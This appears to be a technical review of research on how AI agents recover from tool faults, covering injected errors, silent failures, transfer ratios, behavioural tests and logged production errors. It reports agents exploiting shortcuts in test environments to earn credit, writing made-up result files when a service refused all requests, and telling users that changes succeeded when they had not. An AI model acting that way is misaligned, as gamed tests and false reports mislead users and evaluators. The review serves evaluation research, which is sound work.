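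New test environments also need checking for shortcuts that let an agent earn credit without doing the intended work. An automated reviewer found such a shortcut in 565 of 1,451 task-building rounds. In a test of unfamiliar faults, an agent that used one could appear to have recovered from the fault.

### From confusing inputs to runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues sort their 22 types of fault by where they enter the agent's loop. Four change the wording of the request or of the tools' descriptions, for example by adding typos. Six add a confusing tool, usually one with the same name as the correct tool. Six give misleading information about tools, for example by giving the more expensive tool a name that suggests low cost. The last six are runtime errors, which replace the result of the agent's first call with an error message.

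The researchers trained on the first 16 types and left out all six runtime errors because their training examples were fixed texts, and a runtime error exists only after the agent has made a call. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and used reinforcement learning on 3,905 altered examples. A response could earn up to three points for the correct tool and parameters and one for format. For comparison, they used a model that other researchers had trained from the same base model, by the same recipe, on unaltered examples. The test used 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks, none of which appeared in training.

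This split is wide in fault type, because the agent saw no injected runtime error in training, but narrow in the response it requires. The test gives full credit for a correct call after the error, so the right answer is the same call that was right before it. In the formula above, $q$ is 1 for all six errors. Training on the other 16 types had rewarded the model for producing a correct call however odd the input looked, which is close to what this test requires.

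The results below combine all six runtime errors. "Half altered" is a second model that the researchers trained on a roughly equal mix of altered and unaltered examples.

| 3B model | No faults | Runtime errors | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Trained on unaltered examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Trained on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |
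| Half altered | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points |

Zhou and colleagues report that the gap was 23.1 points after training on altered examples, about 27% smaller than the 31.5 points after training on unaltered ones. They call this their most surprising finding and attribute it to a more persistent habit of retrying. This is a fair test of which examples to train on, but the gap was already 23.7 points before any of this training. Training on altered examples therefore barely changed the gap, while training on unaltered ones widened it.

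Success under runtime errors rose by 4.1 points from the original model, but success without faults rose by 3.5 points, so most of the gain could be general improvement at using tools. If the 1,194 test cases were independent, 4.1 points would be about two standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 199 tasks appear under all six errors and each model comes from a single training run.

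Other models in the same benchmark support the view that ordinary training can damage recovery. Training on unaltered examples raised success without faults and lowered success under runtime errors for all three small models where the comparison is possible:

| Model | No faults, before and after | Runtime errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
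| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.3% → 33.2% |

The damage was far greater when the 3B Qwen model learned by imitating correct examples instead of by reinforcement. Its success under runtime errors fell to 2.1%, while its success without faults barely changed. A developer who compared fault training only with this imitation-trained model could report a very large gain even if fault training did little more than preserve the original model's abilities.

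Training recipes can also move these scores by several points in either direction. Models trained with MUA-RL, which uses longer conversations with simulated users, were compared with their corresponding base models under runtime errors. They scored 6.9 points higher at 8B parameters, 7.2 lower at 14B and 8.9 higher at 32B. A change of 4.1 points from one training run is therefore weak evidence of a new skill.

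### More second calls, and somewhat better ones

The researchers also sorted the failures by what the model did after the error. The model trained on unaltered examples answered without making a usable call in 380 of 1,194 cases. Training on altered examples lowered this to about 240. In one of the 380 cases, a user asked for a bank balance and gave an access token. After a timeout, the model asked for the token again instead of repeating the lookup.

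By these counts, the chance of a second call, $r$, rose from 68% to 80%, and the chance that the call was correct, $c$, rose from 47% to 52%. If only $r$ had changed, success would have risen from 32.3% to about 37.9%. More frequent calling therefore accounts for roughly 5.6 of the 8.9 points between the two trained models, and better calls account for the rest. This division is rough because the extra calls may have come on easier or harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues don't report the same counts for the original model, so we can't tell whether training on altered examples made the model more persistent or only kept it from becoming less persistent.

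The scores for each error suggest some of both:

| Runtime error | Before training | Unaltered examples | Altered examples | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% | +0.5 |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% | 0.0 |
| Refused credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% | +2.0 |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% | +7.5 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% | +5.0 |
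| Schema error | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% | +9.5 |

On timeouts, rate limits and refused credentials, nearly all of the fault-trained model's advantage over the comparison model comes from matching what the original model could already do. On server errors, unreadable responses and schema errors, it also outperforms the original model. With 199 tasks per error, each score is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so these differences are only suggestive.

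A higher score on refused credentials may not be an improvement. The injected message says that the credentials are invalid or expired. A sensible agent would report this to the user, but the test gives no credit for doing so. Averaged over all 21 models, success was 51% after timeouts and 17% after refused credentials. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 66.8% and 3.5%. Some of these models may have correctly recognised that another call was pointless. If so, training that raised the score made them worse at handling real refusals.

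Only the model trained on unaltered examples was given a harder test of persistence, in which the timeout recurred on retries, up to three times. Its success fell from 47.7% to 14.6%, close to the 10.9% expected if it had to succeed three times in a row with a 47.7% chance each time. Running the other model through this test would show whether its persistence lasts beyond one retry. But the timeout always clears eventually, so testing whether an agent stops retrying when it should would require a fault that never clears.

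### What the bug reports establish

The runtime errors stand in for real failures, so it matters how closely they resemble them. Zhou and colleagues link each type of error to published research or to a bug report on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They checked each report by hand and replaced two that described something else. They consider the evidence direct for 18 types and looser for the other four, which all concern misleading or reworded tool descriptions.

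For the six runtime errors, the match is closer in name than in behaviour:

| Injected error, which clears on the next call | Linked bug report |
|---|---|
| A message that the tool timed out | A default setting with no time limit, so the agent hangs forever |
| A message that the credentials are invalid or expired | A missing authorization header, which causes a silent refusal |
| A message that the provider's rate limit is exceeded | Undocumented differences in rate limits between parts of a service |
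| A message that the server failed | A model server that disconnected during a benchmark run |
| A message that the response is unreadable | Malformed output from a model server, after which the software silently dropped the tool call |
| A message that the response has the wrong fields | A change to a tool's definition that crashed a model server |

In at least three of these cases, the injected error is visible to the agent, but the reported problem was not. An agent that hangs because there is no time limit never receives a timeout message. A call refused for a missing header would keep failing until someone changed the code, however often the agent repeated it. The bug reports are good evidence that related failures happen to real users, but they don't show that the injected versions resemble those failures in wording or persistence. One report per type is also too little to show how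 common each type is.

The researchers also list eight further failures from bug reports that the benchmark leaves out. Several are silent, such as a tool reporting success without changing anything, returning out-of-date data, or returning plausible but wrong data. These silent failures would make a better type split than the six runtime errors. They produce no error message, so an agent trained on the existing 22 types could not pass by repeating its call after seeing one.

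### A transfer ratio of 0.37

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides nearly everything needed to calculate a transfer ratio. The researchers trained one model on altered wording and confusing tools, leaving out the six kinds of misleading tool information. They trained another model on all three types of fault. Each training set had 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to fill 3,905 places, and both models trained for the same number of steps.

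| Training of the 3B model | Misleading information | No faults |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered examples | 18.8% | 63.8% |
| Wording and confusing tools | 23.0% | 61.8% |
| Wording, confusing tools and misleading information | 30.3% | 64.8% |

The gain without direct training is 4.2 points, and the gain with it is 11.5:

$$T = \frac{23.0 - 18.8}{30.3 - 18.8} = \frac{4.2}{11.5} \approx 0.37$$

Training on other faults therefore gave about a third of the benefit of training on these ones. The researchers give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points for the smaller gain. If the remaining 7.3 points stay fixed, the share is between about 18% and 48%. The real range is wider, because the 7.3 points are also uncertain and another training run could give different scores.

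Here too, the ratio depends on the baseline. The 18.8% is the score of the model trained on unaltered examples, with the same recipe but about twice as many distinct examples. Using the model's score before training, 16.2%, would give a ratio of 6.8/14.1, or 0.48, but would attribute to fault training improvements that ordinary training also brings.

Calculating the ratio from robustness gaps would overstate the result even more. Training on wording and confusing tools narrowed the gap from 45.0 points to 38.8, and training that also included misleading information narrowed it to 34.5, which gives a ratio of 0.59. This ratio is higher partly because the model trained without misleading information scored 2 points lower on tasks without faults, which narrows its gap.

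The fault types in this split also require fairly similar responses. When a tool is confusing, the agent has to look past a familiar name and choose the tool that fits. Misleading information about cost or speed requires similar care. A ratio of 0.37 between such similar families is no reason to expect as much transfer to silent faults in tool results, where the agent would have to notice that a plausible value is wrong.

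The ratio also cannot show which of the six types benefited. In the main experiment, the model trained on all 16 types gained 26.5 points over the comparison model when a misleading name was paired with a misleading description of cost, but only 5.9 points on a version with neutral names. Calculating a ratio for each type would require leaving the types out of training one at a time.

A ratio would be meaningless for the confusing tools because its denominator, the gain from training on them directly, would be about a tenth of a point. The model trained on all 16 fault types, including confusing tools, had a 49.6% success rate on them, compared with 49.5% for the model trained on unaltered examples. To measure transfer, a developer first needs faults on which direct training works.

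### Mistakes made by other agents

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from mistakes that agents made on their own, rather than from injected faults that alter what a tool returns. The agents operate a desktop computer through the screen and the command line. In one case, a user wants his usual order from a restaurant. Kimi-K3, a large model, fails to open the order history at step 3 but carries on. The problem becomes clear only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reports that it has finished. An agent that takes over partway through finds a wrong situation with no warning, much as it would after a silent fault, and repeating the last action rarely helps.

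The researchers joined tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal computing tasks, into longer workflows for which they knew the correct value at every step. They ran six agents on these, located the step where each failed run first went wrong, and cut the run between 0 and 25 steps later. To make training examples, they had a model continue from the cut with a hint about the mistake, and kept a continuation only if a checking program confirmed that it completed the task. They removed the hints and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these continuations. The test set has 2,250 starting points, cut in the same way from failed runs on 100 other workflows.

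Training on recovery examples raised the rate at which the agent explicitly recognised a problem from 19.9% to 35.2% on test runs that began from the base model's own mistakes. A control model trained on the same amount of text from successful runs in the same workflows reached 23.6%, so most of the improvement came from the recovery examples rather than extra practice. Full recovery remained rare. When the agent took over right after the mistake, the share of cases it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took over 20 or more steps after the mistake, it solved none, either before or after the training.

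The agent could be reporting mistakes as a fixed reaction. Every training example and test case contains a mistake, so an agent that always announced a problem would score 100%. Running the agent from histories without mistakes would reveal false alarms. On a separate benchmark of web tasks, its success rate from a clean start rose from 24.1% to 34.9%, so any false alarms can't have hurt its performance much.

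Hu and colleagues also tested the trained model on other agents' mistakes and concluded that recovery transfers between agents. Right after a mistake by Kimi-K3, the trained model solved 16.6% of cases, while Kimi-K3 solved 11.6%. After mistakes by EvoCUA-32B, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%. The trained model's lead over Kimi-K3 had disappeared by 15 steps after the mistake, and at 20 steps Kimi-K3 solved 23.1% and the trained model 15.2%.

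This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Both agents were among the six whose failed runs supplied the data, and the researchers separated training from test by workflow, not by agent or kind of mistake. Training may therefore have included many of Kimi-K3's other mistakes. The researchers also compared the trained model with the agent that made the mistake. Measuring the effect of training would require the base model's score from the same starting points.

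The same data could support a proper test on a kind of mistake left out of training. Of the 619 failures behind the test set, 57.3% began with a planning or perception mistake, such as choosing records from the wrong year, and only 19.1% with a badly executed action, such as a misplaced click. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution mistakes make up 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, an earlier training set with injected errors. Because their method labels the type of mistake in each failed run, they could train one model only on execution mistakes, train another on an equally large set that includes planning mistakes, and test both on planning mistakes. With the control they already have, they could then calculate a transfer ratio from execution mistakes, which dominate GUI-Reflection, to planning mistakes, which agents make more often on their own.

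## Behavioural tests of what the agent learned

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent remembered an error's wording, reacted in a fixed way or diagnosed the fault. Behavioural tests separate these explanations by changing one feature of a fault, keeping everything else the same and recording what the agent does next. Five recent studies supply such tests or the means to build them. None trained an agent on injected faults, so their results are a baseline that fault training would have to improve on.

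### The same error in a different place

Rewording an error message tests whether the agent has memorised its wording. Developers can also keep most of the words but change the meaning, for example by continuing "service unavailable" with "and has closed permanently". A subtler test moves the message without changing its words, since the agent may have learned to respond to text in one position.

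Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, ran the subtler test on open models. Normally an error reaches the model as a tool result, in a part of the conversation reserved for program output. In the altered version, a program deletes the failed call and its result, then adds a note to the user's message that names the call and quotes the error. The first experiment used 60 scenarios, such as looking up a flight's status, each with three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a transient error, change the value named in the error message after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one, such as a missing permission. The table omits the fixable errors and shows only runs in which the agent got no advice on what to do.

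| Model | Repeated the call after a transient error: tool result → note | Stopped after an unrecoverable error: tool result → note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 100% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 2% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% → 95% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
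| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 92% | 100% → 100% |

With the error in its usual place, two of these models each had a fixed reaction. Llama-3.1-8B kept going almost regardless of the error message, and Qwen3-8B never repeated a call. Llama would have scored 98% on a test with only transient errors, and Qwen3-8B would have scored 100% if all the errors had been unrecoverable. A test needs both kinds of error to show that neither model was telling them apart.

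With the note, five of the eight models handled both kinds of error correctly at least 92% of the time. These models could evidently use the text to tell the errors apart, but the usual placement hid this ability. Fault training that makes such a model repeat calls after transient errors may therefore only bring out an ability that a change of layout also brings out. Developers can check this by testing the model with the note before fault training.

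For Llama, the structure of the conversation affected stopping more than the wording did. Llama-3.1-8B still stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the note also said "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the error in its usual place. It stopped in 2% when a note telling it to stop and inform the user replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the same note came after the failed call.

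A fault-trained agent could therefore pass its tests in one piece of agent software and fail in another that formats errors differently. Researchers should test both the fault-trained agent and the control agent in at least one format absent from training, since untrained models also change their behaviour with the format.

The control could also get the note with advice, because the note can raise success considerably without any training. On the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of that gain came from transient faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%.

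### Faults without an error message

A fixed reaction to error messages has nothing to react to when a tool returns a plausible wrong value. Kraishan's comparison of explicit errors with silent ones tests for this. The study scored four behaviours separately on 24 multi-step tasks:

- **Noticing:** the agent's next message treats the result as a problem. A language model judged this without knowing whether a fault had occurred.
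- **Replanning:** the next action differs from the failed one in its tool or its arguments.
- **Recovery:** the task ends in the same state as the same model's run without a fault.
- **Repetition:** the agent calls the same tool three or more times in a row.

The recovery score needs its own baseline, because agents vary from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

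| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool three or more times | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not scored | None |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Recovery was thus about 4 points lower after a timeout, whereas the drop would have appeared to be 40 points if measured against perfect agreement. Only the missing tool, the one fault that no retry could undo, clearly lowered recovery. When agents repeated a call, they usually changed its arguments. They made three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of runs.

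Wrong values barely affected recovery, even though agents missed 41% of them. Recovery depends on the stored records, but an agent that only reads a wrong value can misinform the user without changing any record. A developer who scores success from records alone could miss this harm before and after fault training.

Separate scores can also reveal changes that cancel out. Kraishan compared models that reason at length before acting with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. If fault training had the same two effects, the success rate would hardly change, and the developer might conclude that training had done nothing. More replanning isn't always better, because after a brief timeout the best action is often to repeat the same call, which this score counts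 as a failure to replan.

A useful test compares how often the agent reports a problem before and after fault training, separately for explicit errors, wrong values and correct results. A rise only for explicit errors would suggest that the agent had learned a fixed reaction to them. A rise in all three cases would mean that it had become more suspicious but no better at diagnosis. If its diagnosis had improved, it would catch more wrong values while raising few extra false alarms.

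Noticing is scored from what the agent writes, so an agent that looks up the value elsewhere without saying so gets no credit. Researchers should count such checks as well. In Kraishan's test, an instruction to check every result raised noticing by only 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in another, and neither increase was distinguishable from chance.

### How long the agent keeps trying

A temporary fault and a permanent one can start with the same message, so an agent's first response may say little about whether it can tell them apart. A test of persistence should keep the message the same, vary only how long the fault lasts, and follow the agent over several attempts. Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is permanent. If a share $p$ of faults are permanent and each retry clears a temporary one with probability $c$, then after $k$ failed retries

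$$P(\text{permanent}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)^k}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, the probability rises from 50% to 71% after one failed retry and 86% after two. An agent that diagnoses should become less willing to retry with each failure, unless the message gives it a reason to wait.

Iannillo and colleagues studied mostly permanent faults in 450 runs, using two models in three kinds of agent software. After a faulty call, agents switched to another tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools 22% of the time, and retried the same tool 21% of the time. Only 38 runs included three or more consecutive calls to a failing tool, although one had twelve. These counts support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that agents "universally treat failures as transient".

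The broader conclusion rests on the models' written reasoning. In a car-price task, for example, the model wrote that permissions might be the problem and that it could stop, then kept trying. This is evidence that an agent can name the right explanation without acting on it. But the experiment can't show whether agents treat permanent and temporary faults alike, because only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were not permanent.

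The software around the model also affected how agents reacted to faults. Agents switched tools after 68% of faulty calls when the software wrote a new plan every round, and after 33% with each of the other two kinds of software. A developer who changes the software along with the training could mistake the software's effect for something the model has learned.

Woo and colleagues provide a clearer, though much smaller, example of agents retrying a permanent fault. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. When the service rejected every request because a token was missing, the agent made 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. It wrote a result file in 2 of 6 runs with the smaller model and 3 of 6 with the larger. It had no data, so it could only have made up the contents. In all 12 runs with the note and advice, it made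 one request, wrote no file and reported the problem.

### Patterns that come from the injector

An agent can also pass a persistence test by counting attempts. In the temporary version of the coding test, the service rejects the first two requests and accepts the third. An agent that always tries three times and then reports failure would pass both this version and the permanent refusal without interpreting either message. The injector by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues allows at most two random faults in a row, so a similar strategy could work there.

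Such a schedule can teach the opposite of what real failures warrant. In the coding test's temporary version, the request after two failures always works, so an agent trained on that schedule would learn to be most confident in a retry at that point. But after two failures in a row, the formula with the figures above gives a 71% chance that the fault is permanent, so the agent should be starting to doubt that a retry will work.

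Faults that always occur on the first call create another pattern, and what the agent learns from it depends on how the rest of the injector works. Training in Zhou and colleagues' harness would reward an agent for simply calling again. In most of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, a permanent fault affects every call to every tool from the first one onward, so an agent trained there could learn to give up on tools and answer from memory. An automated grader might reward that habit, since one gave 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment to an agent that did a unit-conversion task without calling any tool.

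Developers can detect this kind of learning by keeping the error messages and changing the pattern at test time:

| Pattern in training | Change for the test | If the agent learned the pattern | If the agent diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first call always fails | Make the third or sixth call fail instead | It recovers less often | It recovers about as often |
| The third attempt always works | Clear the fault after one, four or six failures, or never | It gives up after the same number of attempts every time | Its attempts depend on the message and the failures so far |
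| After one failure, every tool fails | Let the other tools work | It stops using tools | It tries another tool |
| A wrong value appears only once | Return the same wrong value on every call | It calls again and accepts the repeated value | It checks another source |

Some of these changes make the task harder for any agent, so the test needs a control trained without faults. Suppose a change lowers the control's success rate from 50% to 40% and the fault-trained agent's from 70% to 44%. The gain from fault training falls from 20 points to 4, which suggests that most of it depended on the pattern. If both agents had instead lost 10 points, the gain would still be 20 points.

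Researchers have tried parts of this on agents trained to recover. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues found that their trained agent's advantage shrank when they raised the cap on consecutive faults, but they also raised the cap on total faults, so the effect of either change alone is unknown. Zhou and colleagues found that training on altered examples made their model more likely to call again after an error, but they did not test whether it would stop when the error persisted. Hu and colleagues measured how often a trained agent recognised mistakes, but they included no mistake-free cases, so they could not measure false alarms. The results above on delivery and on noticing silent faults, and those below on the timing of evidence, come only from agents that were not trained to recover.

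### Whether the evidence arrived in time

When an agent accepts a silent fault, it may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. SSCBench, by He and colleagues, shows how to tell the difference. In its airline example, a user asks to change a flight, and the injector blocks the change but returns a success message. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the user that the flight has changed. The agent ignored evidence only in the second run.

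Their method classifies each run in five steps:

1. Confirm that the agent received the false claim, here that the reservation now has the new flight.
2. Decide what would refute the claim. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the success message, and from data that the injector didn't alter to match the claim. It must concern the same reservation after the attempted change, and it must be enough to contradict the claim given what the agent can see.
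3. Find the step $T_E$ at which all of this evidence has first appeared in the conversation.
4. Find the step $T_S$ at which the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or a tool call. Looking up the reservation only to see its status doesn't count.
5. Say that the agent relied on the claim despite timely evidence only if it treated the claim as true and $T_E$ came before $T_S$.

The researchers applied this to 141 runs of the blocked update, across five models. Agents relied on the false claim in 101 of them, or 72%. Contrary evidence appeared in time in only 17 of those runs, appeared too late in 27, and never appeared in 57.

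The rate at which agents ignored evidence should be calculated only from runs in which the evidence arrived in time. The published rates for each model imply 57 such runs (the match with the other 57 is a coincidence). Agents therefore relied on the false claim in 17 of these 57 runs, or 30%, and in all 84 runs without timely evidence. The 72% fairly measures how often the fault spread, but it greatly overstates how often agents disregarded what they had seen.

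This also separates two things that training might improve. An agent avoided the false claim when it both obtained the evidence in time and responded to it:

$$\frac{57}{141} \times \frac{40}{57} = \frac{40}{141} \approx 28\%$$

The first factor, about 40%, would rise if training gave the agent a fixed habit of reading back every record it changes. The second, about 70%, would rise if the agent got better at acting on a contradiction. Either improvement would be useful, but only the second would show that the agent had become better at interpreting evidence.

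The models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna obtained the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false claim once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obtained the evidence in its 30 runs and relied on the claim every time. It failed to check, but these runs do not show that it ignored evidence.

Whether an agent checks a claim can depend on cues in its environment. For four of the models, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. The number of runs in which agents obtained timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which they relied on the false claim rose from 76 to all 115. If a training environment always includes such a cue, the agent may learn to check only when the cue appears, so a test should leave it out.

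Timely evidence doesn't guarantee a good response either. In another fault, the injector moved a return flight to an earlier date that conflicted with the outbound flight. Agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs, although the same tool result contained everything needed to reject it.

### The failures an agent learned from, and others

A more direct way to detect narrow learning is to compare an agent's success on the failures it learned from with its success on other tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, using agents that learn by writing notes, skills or changes to their own software after failing a task, while the underlying models stay fixed. The study does not test fault training, because the failures were the agents' own rather than injected, in simulated household tasks, customer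 service, shopping and web navigation, but the same comparison can be applied to such training.

For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent worked through these without access to correct answers or scores, and its notes could change only in response to failures. After each change, the agent retried the tasks it had just learned from. The researchers also tested it at intervals on tasks it never learned from.

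Across ten models and three ways of storing lessons, agents recovered some of the tasks they had failed but rarely made lasting gains on separate tasks. Some agents got worse on the separate tasks as their notes accumulated. Extending the run to 800 household tasks for three of the models didn't change this.

Success on a retry can overstate learning. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, and its next attempt will succeed one time in five even if it has learned nothing. The same problem would arise if developers measured an agent's improvement on faults selected because it had failed to handle them, so they would need retries by an unchanged agent as a control. Zhao and colleagues included a comparison without notes in a follow-up experiment on five combinations of model, method and task set.

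In that follow-up, they kept only the notes that people had checked and found correct. Recovery of the original tasks improved modestly in all five combinations, but in four of them, success on the separate tasks ended no higher than without notes. Even correct notes were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Many of the lessons were inaccurate. In the notes the researchers reviewed, Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the cause of failure in 31% to 53% of updates, depending on the method and task set, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25% to 39%. Some notes also turned sensible advice into a fixed rule, for example by changing "go back before starting a new search" to "go back from every results page".

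The result may be too pessimistic as a guide to fault training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents improved considerably more on the separate tasks when they learned from successful attempts than when they learned only from failures. Telling the agents whether they had succeeded, or letting them investigate a failure further, helped much less. Fault training usually includes successes, because reinforcement learning rewards recovery and fine-tuning uses examples of it. It could therefore transfer better than notes about failures. To test this, developers can report the trained agent's gain on the exact faults and tasks it trained on alongside its gain on new ones, using the same control for both.

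## Comparing injected faults with errors recorded in production

A developer can compare injected faults with records of real use to learn whether each injected type occurs, how often it occurs, and which real errors have no injected counterpart. A bug report, such as those that Zhou and colleagues linked to their fault types, shows only that a fault occurs. To estimate frequencies, a developer needs a log of all tool calls, including those that worked. To find missing types, someone has to sort the real errors without using the injector's categories.

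### Error counts from nine benchmarks

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted errors before they designed their injector. They ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (about 14%) were errors. A language model then sorted the errors into eight families based on their wording. The last column of the table gives the mix of faults in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), whose injector is meant to reflect common production failures.

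| Error family | Logged by Dong and colleagues | Injected by Dong and colleagues | Injected in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Refused credentials or permission | 17.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Other execution error | 8.3% | 12.5% | 0% |
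| Rate limit | 4.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Network connection | 0.3% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Partial, unreadable or empty data | Not a family | 0% | 10% |

Dong and colleagues deliberately gave the fault families equal shares. If they had followed the logged frequencies, only about one injected fault in 330 would have been a network error, too few for an agent to learn from. Equal shares are sensible for training, but a test meant to predict performance in real use should follow the observed frequencies or report each family separately.

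The equal shares make less difference than they appear to in the table. Repeating the call is often a reasonable first response to server errors, timeouts, rate limits and network errors. These make up 53% of the logged errors and 50% of the injected ones, so a habit of retrying would help about as often in either mix. In the last column they make up 90%. A retry isn't always safe even for these errors, and Dong and colleagues recommend first checking whether a timed-out call took effect.

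The log comes from benchmarks rather than users, although some of its errors are real. Woo and colleagues point out that MCP-Atlas, one of the nine benchmarks, runs tasks on live servers that produce their own rate-limit and schema-mismatch errors. But benchmark designers chose the tasks, and the 17.9% for refused credentials and permissions could partly reflect missing keys in a test set-up.

The mix of errors also depends on which tools an agent uses. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another benchmark, 53.3% of failed shell calls were command or script errors, while 59.5% of failed file operations involved a missing file or other resource. Every failure of the messaging and state tools was a runtime error in the tool. A company whose agents mostly send messages would therefore learn little about its agents' errors from a log of mostly shell commands.

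Counting every error return gives extra weight to faults that persist when the agent retries. Suppose ten tasks each hit a timeout that clears on the next call, and in ten others the agent tries a call three times and is denied permission each time. The log then contains 10 timeouts and 30 permission errors, although each fault affected ten tasks. Counting each kind of error once per task would avoid this.

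### Training on the logged families

Dong and colleagues injected the eight families of faults into 557 simulated services modelled on widely used real ones. Nine models attempted tasks in these services, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1,170 recovery rules by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 54,000 of its own successful runs. They had given it a recovery rule as a hint in some of these runs, and they removed the hint before training. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, with faults in two of every eight attempts.

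They tested the agent on AgentNoiseBench, the benchmark that Chen, Cai and colleagues had used for NoisyAgent. In the table below, EnvScaler is an agent that other researchers trained in simulated services without injected faults, and the overall score is the average of the two noisy scores.

| 8B model | τ²-bench, clean | τ²-bench, noisy | VitaBench, clean | VitaBench, noisy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
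| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9% | 27.1% | 15.8% | 9.3% | 18.2% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 45.9% | 17.5% | 12.3% | 29.1% |

NoisyAgent scored 25.9% overall and 14.2% on VitaBench, where it did better than Agent-Reflex. Dong and colleagues took these figures from the NoisyAgent paper and note, consistent with its appendix, that NoisyAgent was trained with reinforcement learning on the same domains as the test. This training makes the two agents hard to compare.

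Much of Agent-Reflex's improvement has nothing specific to do with noise. EnvScaler is the closest thing to a control, because Agent-Reflex reused its reinforcement-learning tasks. On τ²-bench, Agent-Reflex beat it by 18.8 points with noise and by 24.2 points without. Only on VitaBench was the margin larger with noise, at 3.0 points compared with 1.7. (The noisy scores also count a success only if the noise never threw the agent off course, so the difference between a clean and a noisy score isn't a pure robustness gap.)

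These results also don't show that basing the injector on logged errors helped. The researchers removed parts of the training method one at a time, but they didn't report a run that replaced the logged error families with invented ones, or a run that injected the families at their observed frequencies instead of in equal shares.

Dong and colleagues describe the noise in the test as unseen because another group designed it and it comes from a different injector. But some of it is failures with an explicit status code, which the eight families already cover. Agent-Reflex's performance on incomplete and misleading tool results is more interesting, because all eight families are explicit errors. These were the only two kinds of tool noise on which it had a statistically clear lead over both EnvScaler and the original model. The lead may be transfer from explicit errors to silent faults. It may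 also come from the recovery rules, some of which require the agent to check every returned record against the request. Separating these explanations would require a control trained on the same rules without any faults.

### Errors blamed on the wrong cause

A log of real use gives the right error frequencies only if its labels are correct. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that the labels are often wrong. They studied 47,828 shell commands that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, ran on Windows for six developers at one company over 11 weeks. A command passes through several layers of software before it runs, and any layer can alter it. For example, a layer that strips quotation marks turns `console.log("test")` into `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test` instead of the text "test".

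The researchers sent the recorded commands through the same layers again, without executing them, and compared what arrived with what the agent had written. Of the 11,982 commands containing text at risk of alteration, 1,199 changed, or 2.5% of all commands. These changes affected 65 of the 199 sessions that contained any at-risk command, so the fault looks much more common when counted by session than by command.

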